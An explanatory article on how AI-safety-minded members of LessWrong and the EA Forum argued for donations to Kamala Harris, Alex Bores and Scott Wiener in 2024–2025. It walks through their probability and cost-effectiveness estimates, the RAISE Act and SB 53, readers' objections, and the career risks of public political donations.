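# AI safety political donation recommendations on LessWrong and the EA Forum, 2024–2025

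## From the 2022 Flynn campaign to the 2024 presidential election

In 2024 and 2025, some people worried about advanced AI began asking one another on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to donate to US political candidates. They supported their appeals with probabilities and cost-effectiveness estimates, reasoning that a political donation made sense if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe more than the same money would elsewhere. The main appeals of 2024 were for Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential nominee. The best known came in October 2025, for Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, two state legislators running for Congress.

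LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose group interested in how to reason well, and hosts much writing on AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good with money and time. Readers of both forums vote posts and comments up or down, and many care most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Eric Neyman, who wrote the best-known appeals, is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, and also blogs about elections. In 2020 he argued that voting for Joe Biden was a good use of an effective altruist's time.

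### The rules on political money

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, caps what one person may give a candidate for federal office. The cap for 2025 and 2026 is $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). It was $3,300 in the previous cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor may now give one candidate $7,000, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Money given directly to a campaign under these limits is called hard money, and only citizens and permanent residents may give it.

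Hard-money donations are publicly disclosed. Once a donor's gifts pass $200 in an election cycle, the campaign must report the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*. If the candidate loses the primary, the campaign has 60 days to refund any money meant for the general election, or to reassign it to another election or another donor, according to the FEC's *General contributions after a primary loss*. Only $3,500 of a full $7,000 donation is therefore at risk in the primary.

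Anyone who wants to spend more can give to a super PAC. These groups grew out of two court rulings in 2010. They may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat a candidate, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* stresses that they may not give to the candidate's campaign or coordinate with it. Political Law Briefing (2026) describes the same rules for the 2026 elections. Super PACs also report their donors, but a listed donor may be another organisation, which can hide the money's original source. A dollar of hard money generally helps a candidate more than a dollar of super PAC money because the campaign controls it, can hire staff with it and pays less for television time.

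AI safety donations usually go to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. These charities may run non-partisan voter education, but the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* bars them absolutely from supporting or opposing a candidate. The IRS lets a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, take part in campaigns as long as politics is not its primary activity, and the public generally does not learn who its donors are. The ban on campaigning by charities is one reason the appeals came from individuals and not from the organisations that employed them.

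### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

In 2022 effective altruists backed Carrick Flynn, a co-founder of the AI governance research centre GovAI, in the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district. He ran chiefly on preventing pandemics. Individual effective altruists gave about $900,000, by one forum member's estimate. Outside groups spent about $12.3 million supporting Flynn and $1.7 million supporting his main opponent, Andrea Salinas. Most of the outside spending for Flynn came from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Salinas won with about 38% of the vote to Flynn's 19%.

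A local Democratic organiser said on the EA Forum afterwards that voters had seen Flynn's advertisements, often three in an hour of television, and still asked her what he had done. Federal records showed fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family, and more than 750 to Salinas. Donors could have checked for that kind of local support before giving.

In another post-mortem, a critic complained that prominent members had recommended the campaign without much idea of what difference a donation would make beyond the money the campaign would have raised anyway. A rough estimate did exist, but the critic thought it far too optimistic. In the comments, the critic guessed that an extra dollar in such a well-funded race had a 1 in 500 million chance of changing the result. Another commenter divided a 50% chance of winning by a $1 million budget and got 1 in 2 million for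 an ordinary House primary, but that is an average and a poor guide to the effect of the next dollar. Readers also cited a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that early fundraising predicts who wins primaries. On Bonica's curve, Flynn's share of the money corresponded to a roughly 85% chance of winning. Early fundraising may predict wins simply because donors prefer likely winners, though, and Flynn's largest backer had other reasons for giving.

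### The case for Harris

In August 2024, Alex Lintz and a group of volunteers posted *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* on the EA Forum. The post opened with the narrow margins of recent presidential elections: Biden won in 2020 by 42,918 votes across three states, Trump in 2016 by 77,744, and Bush in 2000 by 537. Lintz estimated that one extra net Democratic vote in a swing state cost about $1,000 to several thousand dollars, and argued that good groups were underfunded because most political donors do not look for the cheapest votes.

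Lintz estimated from this that $10 million, spent well, had a 0.16% chance of changing who won, and laid out the steps in a revised version for LessWrong in September. At $2,000 a vote, $10 million buys 5,000 votes. Lintz used polls that had Trump 1.7 points ahead in Pennsylvania, and a bell curve around that lead, to calculate the chance that Trump would win the state by fewer than 5,000 votes. Lintz multiplied this by the 35% chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election, then lowered the result because only a quarter of the money would go to Pennsylvania and a dollar spent in the other swing states would have less than half the effect. The range was 0.11% to 0.46%.

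The August post also rated such donations as at least five times as good as the charities that GiveWell recommends, which are mostly in global health. Biden's administration had asked Congress for about $4.4 billion a year more for global health than Trump's had, or at least $16 billion over a term. A 0.16% chance of $16 billion is worth about $26 million, or $2.60 per dollar donated. Lintz assumed that government aid does a tenth as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, which makes election giving about a quarter as good as giving to those charities. The estimate rises to five times as good only because Lintz also assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that foreign aid makes up 5% of what the election is worth.

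The August version discussed AI mostly in an appendix, but Lintz made it central in the version for LessWrong. Heads of leading AI companies were talking of human-level AI before 2030, so the next president might well be in office during the decisive years. Lintz therefore rated the two candidates on the traits that would matter then. Trump rated higher on willingness to act outside conventional politics and on getting projects done. Harris rated higher on most of the others, and much higher on judging arguments, respecting democratic norms and not being driven by power. Lintz rated the comparison "unclear" on appreciation of AI risk itself.

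Lintz then estimated the difference, using numbers Lintz called rough and made up. Lintz put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) before 2032 at 25%. If it came, Lintz put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. Multiplying the five-point gap by 25% gives 1.25 percentage points. Lintz doubled that to allow for nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, then multiplied it by the chance that donations would flip the election. This gave a reduction in existential risk of 0.003% to 0.01% for each $10 million. The central estimate works out to 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $10 million, or $25 million per basis point.

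The result depends entirely on the five-point gap. The closest thing to evidence for that gap was a March 2024 survey of 26 AI safety and governance experts, conducted while Biden was still running. Their median answer was that the future would be worth 9% more in expectation if he won. A reader who thought Trump would be the slightly safer president would enter a negative gap into the same formula and get a negative result.

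### What one vote is worth

Around the start of September, Neyman explained on the EA Forum why an extra vote's chance of deciding the next election is 30 to 60 times lower than the roughly 1 in 100,000 that a margin of 42,918 votes might suggest.

Such close results are partly luck. Neyman gave a 20–25% chance that fewer than 100,000 votes would decide the 2024 election. Nobody knows in advance where the deciding votes will be, either. A campaigner who followed the best forecast in August 2016 might have knocked on doors in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

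Neyman based his own estimate on forecaster Nate Silver's election model. Silver had found that if Harris did one percentage point better in Pennsylvania and nothing else changed, her chance of winning the presidency rose from 47.7% to 49.6%, about 2 points. One percentage point in Pennsylvania is about 68,000 votes, so a single extra vote there had about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of changing the result (2% divided by 68,000). Neyman called a one-in-a-million increase in Harris's chances a "microHarris", which made a Pennsylvania vote worth 0.3 microHarrises. Using Silver's ratings of how much votes count in different states, he put a typical swing-state vote at 0.17 (1 in 6 million) and a random American vote at 0.036. Switching a voter from Trump to Harris counts double.

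Lintz and Neyman reached similar cost estimates, partly by coincidence. Lintz estimated that a vote would improve Harris's chance of winning about twice as much as Neyman estimated for a typical swing-state vote, but put the cost per vote at $2,000, while Neyman guessed $1,000. On both sets of figures, raising Harris's chance of winning by one in a million cost around $6,000 across the swing states. On Neyman's, it cost closer to $3,000 if all the money went to Pennsylvania.

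Neyman was much less sure how much that chance was worth than how large it was. He would have been surprised if his estimate of the odds was off by more than a factor of five, but he wrote that his estimate of how good a Harris presidency would be for the world could be off by a factor of a hundred and might even have the wrong sign. He thought AI policy would go better under Harris, and tentatively ranked donations to elect her above everything outside AI but below donations to groups working directly on AI governance in the United States.

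A week before the vote, with the race still even, Neyman's estimate for Pennsylvania had risen to about 1 in 1 million. Trump won the state by roughly 120,000 votes. At $2,000 a vote, closing that gap would have cost about $240 million. The result does not refute a forecast that gave $10 million a 0.16% chance of changing the outcome, and a single election can do little to confirm it.

Not every such appeal was about AI yet. In a short note the same summer, Neyman drew attention to Amish Shah, a Democrat who had just won his primary for a competitive House seat in Arizona. Neyman wanted Shah to win, first because Shah supported animal rights and second because it would help Democrats take the House. He put Shah's chance of winning at 50% and later lowered it to 30%.

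### Objections from readers

The August post had cited a speech Harris gave in November 2023, while in Britain for an AI safety summit, as a sign that she took existential risk seriously. The user Larks considered the speech closer to a rejection, saying that Harris mentioned the danger to humanity once, out of courtesy to her hosts, and then turned to present harms such as trouble with health insurance. Lintz accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage.

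The cost of a vote was harder to debate because Lintz relied on experts and on research that political groups keep from their opponents. Readers of an earlier appeal, written when Biden was the nominee, had already objected to figures they could not check.

Others objected to the partisanship. One commenter under *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* pointed out that forum readers had voted down an "EA case for Trump" as one-sided, but were now voting up a post that was less even-handed. The commenter also thought politicising AI safety was one of the most harmful things anyone could do to it, because more people would come to worry about AI over time unless they had already become entrenched on one side. Lintz replied that the post contained little about AI, did not appear on the front page and would make little difference. The first point did not carry over to the September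 version. There, Lintz called politicisation a real concern but still expected one more post to have little effect.

Another user wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, to take the post down. The user argued that half the country rejected the post's account of Trump, that he had an even chance of becoming president, and that an apparent endorsement might raise questions about the charity's tax exemption. The tax argument looks the weakest, since the post was a user's own and the IRS rule is aimed at what a charity itself does and says, although it also covers indirect participation.

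A LessWrong reader asked what the health of American democracy had to do with AI risk, and argued that an autocratic government might find it easier to stop AI development because fewer people would need convincing. Few people are likely to accept that argument, but the question was fair, because two of the three traits on which Harris won by a wide margin concerned democracy and power, and Lintz had mostly asserted that they were relevant to AI catastrophe without arguing for it.

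### The veto of SB 1047

Meanwhile, SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Wiener wrote as a state senator, had reached the governor of California. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

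Wiener and Newsom are both Democrats, so party was evidently a poor guide to who would spend effort on AI safety and who would block it. Over the next year, the forum appeals moved from a party's nominee to individual legislators who had sponsored AI safety bills. Donors could now judge candidates' views by reading their bills instead of guessing from speeches. In notes on the EA Forum in October 2025, Neyman called SB 1047 his favourite AI safety bill and SB 53, the Wiener bill that became law in 2025, the best to have passed anywhere in the country. He praised Wiener for having spent "a huge amount of political capital" on AI safety.

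The size of the races also mattered. The 2020 presidential election cost $5.7 billion, while one forum commenter estimated that an ordinary House primary cost perhaps $1 million, so a few hundred donors giving the legal maximum could supply a large part of a campaign's budget. A primary in a safe Democratic seat is also a choice among Democrats, which partly answers the objection that donors would be taking sides between the parties. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act on safety plans and incident reports for the largest AI models, was running in such a primary.

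## October 2025: the case for donating to Alex Bores

Bores announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for Congress, and Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) the same day. Neyman considered the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever seen. He planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000 and thought many readers should too.

Bores wanted to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides the seat. Neyman gave Bores about a 20% chance of winning and Micah Lasher 50–60%. Lasher sat with Bores in the state Assembly and had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. He beat Bores in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

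Neyman asked readers to donate through a special link so that the campaign would know the money came from people who cared about AI safety. He apologised for asking them to decide within a day and said that anyone who felt unready should wait, though he thought waiting would make a donation about 20% less effective. He also warned that a public donation to a Democrat could hurt a later application for a federal job.

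### The RAISE Act

Neyman's main reason for backing Bores was the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill passed in June 2025 by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to the party counts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2025).

The bill applied to developers that had trained a "frontier model" and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. As passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. A smaller model trained to imitate a frontier model also counted if its training cost more than $5 million.

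These developers had to write, follow and publish a plan for preventing "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by an AI acting on its own. Developers also had to keep test results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model counted as an incident if it showed that the risk of critical harm had risen. The strictest clause banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

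Mowshowitz, an AI blogger whose reading of the bill Neyman recommended, strongly supported the bill but considered it too weak on its own. He thought it would affect only a handful of companies, most of which already published similar plans. One of his readers regretted that legislators had cut whistleblower protections from the final version.

Hochul weakened the bill further through chapter amendments, which are changes a New York governor can negotiate with the legislature before signing (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She first proposed replacing the whole text with that of California's SB 53, as Issie Lapowsky (2025) reported for the news site Transformer. She and the legislature then reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in 2026.

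Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and won a new state office to oversee AI developers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. Only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must now write a safety plan, so a company could spend heavily on a powerful model without having to write one until its revenue reached that level. Fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The theft of a model now counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The new text is stricter in one respect, lowering the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Hochul signed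 the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

Neyman had warned in a footnote that this might happen. The final law adds much less to California's law than the bill he praised would have, but the governor's edits are weak evidence of how hard Bores worked for the original.

### Why Neyman trusted Bores

In Albany, a bill gets a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers allow it. Neyman wrote that technology companies' heavy spending against the RAISE Act, and their implied threat to campaign against legislators who helped it, would normally have killed the bill despite its wide support. Bores got it to a vote by using up goodwill he had earned with the leaders. Neyman took this as evidence that Bores would put AI safety ahead of easier causes in Congress too.

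The lobbying did happen, but the amount spent on it is uncertain. The sponsors' own statement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), refers to millions of dollars. Lapowsky cited more than $300,000 spent against AI regulation in the state that year by one group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Neyman was also impressed by how well Bores understood the subject. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and Neyman described him as the first New York state legislator with any degree in the field. Bores had answered hostile questions about the bill on the Assembly floor, and AI policy experts who had worked with him spoke highly of his technical knowledge. Neyman had met Bores and found him unusually honest. He also liked that Bores was a vegetarian, had sought state funding for research on meat alternatives, and wanted to limit presidential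 power.

Neyman's main reservation was that Bores had worked at Palantir, a data company. Neyman considered many of Palantir's activities "pretty evil", but as far as he knew Bores had not worked on those. Bores said he had left because of the company's work for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Bores joined Palantir in November 2014, became one of a few people leading its federal work, and left in March 2019, according to City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). He said in 2022 that he quit when the company decided to renew its ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. The renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left, though his spokesperson said he had expected it. People inside and outside Palantir had been objecting to the contract well before then. Bores said he never worked on it himself, and his spokesperson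 said he had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. This history has little bearing on how he would vote on AI, but it gave opponents an easy line of attack in a Democratic primary, and Neyman's estimate did not explicitly account for that.

### The price of a percentage point

Neyman estimated separately how much a donation would improve Bores's chance of winning and how much good Bores would do in office. He thought he could estimate the chance of winning far more precisely, although the result depends equally on both.

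Neyman usually assumes that in a primary with little media attention, an extra $100 of advertising wins one more vote. He tripled this for NY-12 because advertising in New York is expensive and because the district's wealthy residents would give a lot to the candidates, making each additional dollar less effective. An extra 1,000 votes would then cost $300,000. Neyman admitted that he had no good source for the $100 figure, which he based on experts' casual remarks and his own sense of what campaigns spend. Votes in a close general election cost much more because most voters will not leave their party. One commenter guessed perhaps $2,500 each.

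Those 1,000 votes would matter only if Bores was otherwise going to lose by fewer than 1,000. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes would be 1.1% of the total. In his simplest model, the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. He multiplied this by two-thirds, the chance that Bores would be one of the top two in such a close race, and by one half, the chance that he would then finish second, to get 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A simulation based on guesses at each candidate's vote share gave 1.45%, which Neyman preferred. That figure was for 1% of the vote, and adjusting it to 1,000 votes raised it to 1.6%.

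On these figures, $300,000 buys a 1.6% chance of changing the result, which is about $190,000 per percentage point. (Neyman's post once gives this as $210,000, but the arithmetic that follows uses $190,000.)

Neyman thought that early donations would do better than this. Politicians and unions like to endorse candidates who might win, and they use fundraising to judge a candidate's chances. A big early total can also persuade possible rivals not to run. Political operatives had told him that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money, and he chose the low end because operatives have an incentive to make donating sound urgent. Halving $190,000 gives $95,000 per percentage point for donations made later in 2025.

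Because campaigns publicise what they raise on the first day, he divided by 2.5 instead for launch day, which gives about $75,000. Another candidate, city council member Erik Bottcher, had just set a state record with $683,000. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, according to City & State.

The last adjustment was for Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors to fight AI regulation, which might spend more against Bores if he raised more. Neyman thought it 80% likely to oppose Bores in any case. If it did, an extra $1 million for Bores might provoke it to spend another $300,000. He also allowed a 5% chance that the extra $1 million would lead it to spend about $2 million on a race it would otherwise have skipped. He counted a super PAC's dollar as worth a quarter of an early donor's, so the provoked spending would cancel about 8.5% of a donation, which he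 rounded up to 10%. That raised the price of a percentage point to $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 later in the year.

Neyman recommended $7,000 rather than $3,500 because of the value he placed on early totals. Donors would get the second $3,500 back if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought 80% likely, but it would still count towards the total that impressed endorsers. He attributed at least half of an early donation's value to that effect, so a dollar of the second $3,500 would do at least half as much good as an ordinary early dollar, at a fifth of the expected cost. In April 2026, after the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary, he lowered his recommendation to $3,500. Refunds can be slow, and Neyman recalled that one losing campaign had taken about nine months to contact him about his.

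### Dickens's check

In November 2025, Michael Dickens rebuilt this calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check* on the EA Forum. He broke it into seven inputs: the cost of a vote, turnout, the spread of possible margins, the chance that Bores would be in the top two, the chance that he would be the one behind, the discount for provoked spending, and the multiplier for early money. Neyman had used a single number for each input. Dickens replaced most of these numbers with ranges and combined the inputs in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities.

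Dickens gave even odds that the cost of a percentage point was between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's equivalent range was $40,000 to $170,000 for donations on launch day, which Dickens inferred would be about $49,000 to $210,000 for donations later in 2025. The geometric mean of Dickens's range is about $117,000, close to Neyman's $105,000. The match is weak evidence that Neyman was right, because Dickens had mostly centred his ranges on Neyman's guesses. He added a better idea of how far off those guesses could be.

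Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote, which Dickens could only estimate to within a factor of ten. In 15 minutes of searching he found a 2007 paper in which Bombardini and Trebbi estimated it at $145, but their figure was for general elections between 1990 and 2000. In a study by Gerber, campaign mail sent to randomly chosen households gained one vote for every 12 households, and Dickens thought the price this implied was implausibly low. He judged $300 reasonable for New York and guessed that another five to ten hours of research would produce a firmer figure. Turnout was less of a problem, though it had varied from about 90,000 in the last three primaries to 45,000 in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016.

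Dickens suspected that the 10% discount for provoked spending was too small, though he kept it as his central value. One reason he gave for super PAC money being less effective was his understanding that super PACs cannot directly advertise for or against particular candidates. They can, and the following month Leading the Future launched an advertisement attacking Bores, as Lapowsky reported. Correcting this mistake supports Dickens's suspicion that the discount should be larger.

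Dickens did not test whether electing Bores would make an AI catastrophe less likely. He wrote that this was what donors really cared about and that it was much harder to estimate.

### What a seat in Congress would be worth

Neyman estimated that electing Bores to Congress would reduce existential risk by 0.02 percentage points (two basis points), or 1 in 5,000. He thought existential risk would be about 5 percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise than if they were generally unwise. He attributed 10% of those decisions, weighted by importance, to Congress, and guessed that having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the product of these three figures because he expected about half of Bores's influence to come from outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

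Neyman described several ways Bores could have that much influence. A single representative can sometimes steer a small part of a large spending bill, and Neyman thought Bores could plausibly get $1 billion for AI safety into a federal budget of $7 trillion. Bores might be the only member of Congress who made AI safety a priority, which would give him some say over the details of AI bills. He could also sponsor a major safety law if the politics became more favourable, perhaps after the 2028 presidential election. Neyman estimated that if Bores won the seat, he would have a 4% chance of later becoming a senator and a 4% chance of joining the cabinet. A win despite industry spending against him might also encourage other legislators to sponsor similar bills.

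A commenter combined the two estimates to calculate the cost of reducing existential risk. If electing Bores would reduce the risk by two basis points, raising his chance of winning by one percentage point would reduce it by 0.02 basis points. At $85,000 to $105,000 per percentage point, that comes to $4–5 million per basis point of existential risk. The commenter had seen $100 million per basis point used as the standard for a good bet, so donating to Bores looked about 20 times as cost-effective as the standard required. It also looked about five times as cost-effective as donating to elect Harris, for which Lintz's central estimate was $25 million per basis point.

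The 2% is the weakest number in Neyman's estimate. If all 535 members of Congress had equal influence, each would account for about 0.2% of its decisions, so Neyman was assuming that Bores would have about ten times the average member's influence on AI. That could be right for a specialist in a field few colleagues follow. If Bores had only average influence, the cost would rise to roughly $40–50 million per basis point, which is still within the commenter's standard but worse than Lintz's figure for Harris.

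The benefit also depends on who would have held the seat instead, and Neyman did not discuss Lasher's views on AI. All 95 Assembly Democrats who voted on the RAISE Act supported it, so Bores would probably have differed from another Manhattan Democrat more in how much effort he put into AI safety than in how he voted.

Neyman also compared the donation with other AI safety spending. At the launch-day price, the equivalent of a certain victory would cost $8.5 million, though he did not claim that this sum would actually win the race. He estimated that electing Bores would, on average, bring technical safety research about $50 million more a year in government funding. He expected those grants to be less well chosen than those made by AI safety donors, but thought billionaires were already funding the best technical work.

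Training people for government work on AI safety was a closer competitor. Neyman guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could produce one additional career in the field, so $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. He also rated Bores two to three times better than the next-best political opportunity, but could not say much about the others because most were sensitive.

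### The dispute over "pro-innovation"

One LessWrong commenter questioned whether Bores would improve Congress. The commenter had read through his social media and found most of it reasonable, but objected to a thread about SB 53. In it, Bores wrote that AI had to be safe and trustworthy for America to win the AI race, and that "pro-safety is the pro-innovation position". Bores also praised Hochul for setting up Empire AI, a state-backed research project.

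The commenter thought that racing would leave less time to make AI safe, and that the best hope of survival was for governments to ban frontier AI development until someone worked out how to do it safely. The commenter reasoned that an average Democrat might go along with a ban if opinion shifted, but a committed supporter of innovation might resist one, so Bores could be worse than the average Democrat even though he made modest safety rules more likely. The commenter acknowledged that politicians often feel pressure to talk this way and that this was the only concern.

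The commenter also doubted that safety could be good for innovation, reasoning that if it were, companies would adopt it without being forced to. One reply countered that companies can fall into a race to the bottom, in which each gains by cutting corners while risking a disaster that ruins the whole industry, much as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Another said that a company may want a rule that binds everyone but be unwilling to bear the cost alone, just as a billionaire can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

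These replies answer the economic point but not the worry about a ban, and the thread was consistent with Bores's other remarks. He told a reporter that basic rules are "a very pro-innovation stance if done well" and that the most trustworthy AI would win, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. He also said he had rejected bills that he thought would have unintended consequences for the industry. If a donor expected most of the benefit to come from transparency rules and incident reports, such remarks were a reasonable way to win votes for those measures. But a donor who thought only a ban would be enough had reason to doubt that Neyman's 2% was even positive.

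## Scott Wiener, career costs and the turn to political giving

On 22 October 2025, two days after Bores, Scott Wiener announced that he was running for Congress in San Francisco. Neyman recommended him the same day and gave him the legal maximum of $7,000. Neyman estimated that a donation to Wiener that day was about 75% as good as a launch-day donation to Bores, and told readers to give Bores the maximum first.

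Neyman most admired Wiener for trying again after SB 1047 failed. The fight over that bill had brought Wiener personal attacks and powerful enemies in the technology industry, but the next year he introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires developers to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risks and a summary of the risks from their models. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Neyman wrote that companies would face consequences only if they lied. This is slightly too simple, because a company could also break the law by failing to publish or report. Neyman thought the law was too weak, but advocates who had worked on it told him that Wiener understood the technical details and helped shape them.

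Neyman also thought Wiener was probably the most effective of the country's roughly 8,000 state legislators. His evidence was thin, consisting of his own impression, the agreement of a couple of policy people, and ChatGPT's answer that Wiener was the most effective in California. Much of Wiener's record was on housing, which Neyman expected to remain his first priority in Congress unless AI became a major political issue. Neyman was more confident that Bores would keep working on AI safety.

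### The discount for Pelosi

Wiener's main disadvantage was that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, held the seat and had not said whether she would retire. (She had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047.) Neyman guessed that she was 60% likely to retire, and admitted he had very little to go on. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran, or about 30% overall.

Neyman compared donations to Wiener with a dollar given to Bores on launch day. He estimated that a dollar would improve Wiener's chances 90% as much as it would have improved Bores's if Pelosi retired, and 30% as much if she ran. Weighted by the odds of her retiring, that averages 66%. He thought electing Wiener would do 87.5% as much good as electing Bores, because Wiener would probably do less for AI safety in the House but was more likely to reach higher office. Multiplying 66% by 87.5% gives 58%. Neyman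 added 6 percentage points for the chance that a strong launch would help persuade Pelosi to retire. He added another 11 for showing Wiener that AI safety donors would support him after a damaging fight, but explained that figure only to people who asked.

Donors could instead wait for Pelosi to decide whether to retire. Neyman calculated that waiting made sense only if a donor had another use for the money that was at least 72% as good as giving it to Bores. He considered almost all other giving less than 20% as good, so he advised most people to donate at once. He made an exception for people in federal policy jobs, whose careers might suffer if they backed a challenger to such a powerful incumbent. The advice depended heavily on his guess about how likely Pelosi was to retire. If the chance was only 20%, the threshold fell from 72% to 42%.

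Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November, and Neyman appealed again to readers who had held back. The uncertainty was gone by then, but donations no longer had the extra value of launch-day money. By his earlier formula, a dollar given to Wiener after her retirement was worth about 78% of a dollar given to Bores on his launch day, almost the same as a dollar given on Wiener's first day.

The refund rules were also less generous than in New York. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so Wiener might well face another Democrat in November. He would then need a donor's second $3,500 for a competitive race, and the donor would not get it back if he lost.

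### Twenty-five times better than a charity

In late December 2025, after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Neyman wrote that donating to Bores that month was about 25 times better than donating to a standard AI safety charity. His example was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds work on existential risk. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, he guessed that donating to Bores was about 10 times better. He did not show a calculation for either number.

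The difference comes from what Neyman hopes for if AI does not take over. In another note he put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future would then go extremely well at only 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 15% chance of the very good outcomes, where he thinks most of the future's potential value lies. Raising the 75% by one point lifts that chance to 15.2%, while raising the 20% by one point lifts it to 15.75%, nearly four times the gain. Neyman wanted "smart, sane, and selfless" people to make the big decisions about advanced AI, and he thought Bores's competence and honesty would help with this too.

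One commenter objected that people disagree much more about what makes a future good than about which disasters to prevent. A donor who agrees would use the figure of 10 rather than 25. Even the lower figure depends on Bores having a large effect in Congress, which was the weakest part of Neyman's original estimate.

### What a public donation can cost

When he recommended Wiener, Neyman repeated his warning that a public donation could lose someone a federal job. This concern predated both campaigns. In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, posted on 11 May 2025, Daniel Filan (2025) reported hearing from several people in AI governance that applicants were accidentally ruling themselves out of policy jobs with donations of less than $10.

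*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide online by 20 October 2025, gave the fullest account of how donating could hurt a career. Its author, who works on the technical side, had consulted about seven policy people. The risk was clearest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom the White House screens for loyalty. The author had heard that one person lost a fairly important post over a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton made years earlier.

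Most federal employees, about 2.4 million, are civil servants, and the law forbids the government from choosing them by political affiliation. The author had heard no comparable stories about these jobs but thought the Trump administration might be checking donations anyway. The guide estimated that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made a civil service job about 20% harder to get, with less effect on technical posts. The author based these views on conversations, and nobody in the debate produced hiring data.

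The author advised people who were seriously considering a policy career and open to working under Republicans not to donate, except for large donors who would give only to Republicans. Most other readers could take a questionnaire, and the author advised those who scored at least 11 not to donate to Democrats. A security clearance adds 4 points, or 2 for someone who could probably get one. Willingness to work for the Trump administration adds 3. A past donation to Clinton, Biden or Harris subtracts 2, and an obvious connection to AI safety or effective altruism subtracts 1.

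A 32-year-old American with a PhD and two years at a big AI company might get 4 points, plus 2 for being able to get a clearance. Being reliable, producing steady research and working well with people of any party would add 3. Subtracting 1 for a public connection to AI safety leaves 8, so this person can donate. If the same person would work for Trump, the score rises to 11 and the advice is not to donate. The author called the system "kind of silly", since some of the factors actually multiply rather than add, but thought it would usually beat half an hour of unaided thought. The author deliberately designed it to let most people donate, because they could not imagine the government badly needing more than about 40 such specialists while still being picky about their donations.

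### Neyman's break-even rule

Neyman also offered a formula based on *p*, the chance that a donor will later try for a federal job, and *r*, the good the donor would do in that job as a fraction of the good Bores would do if elected. Under this formula, a technical researcher with no recent donations to Democrats should give Bores $7,000 if *p* × *r* is below 2%. For a governance researcher, the limit is 1%.

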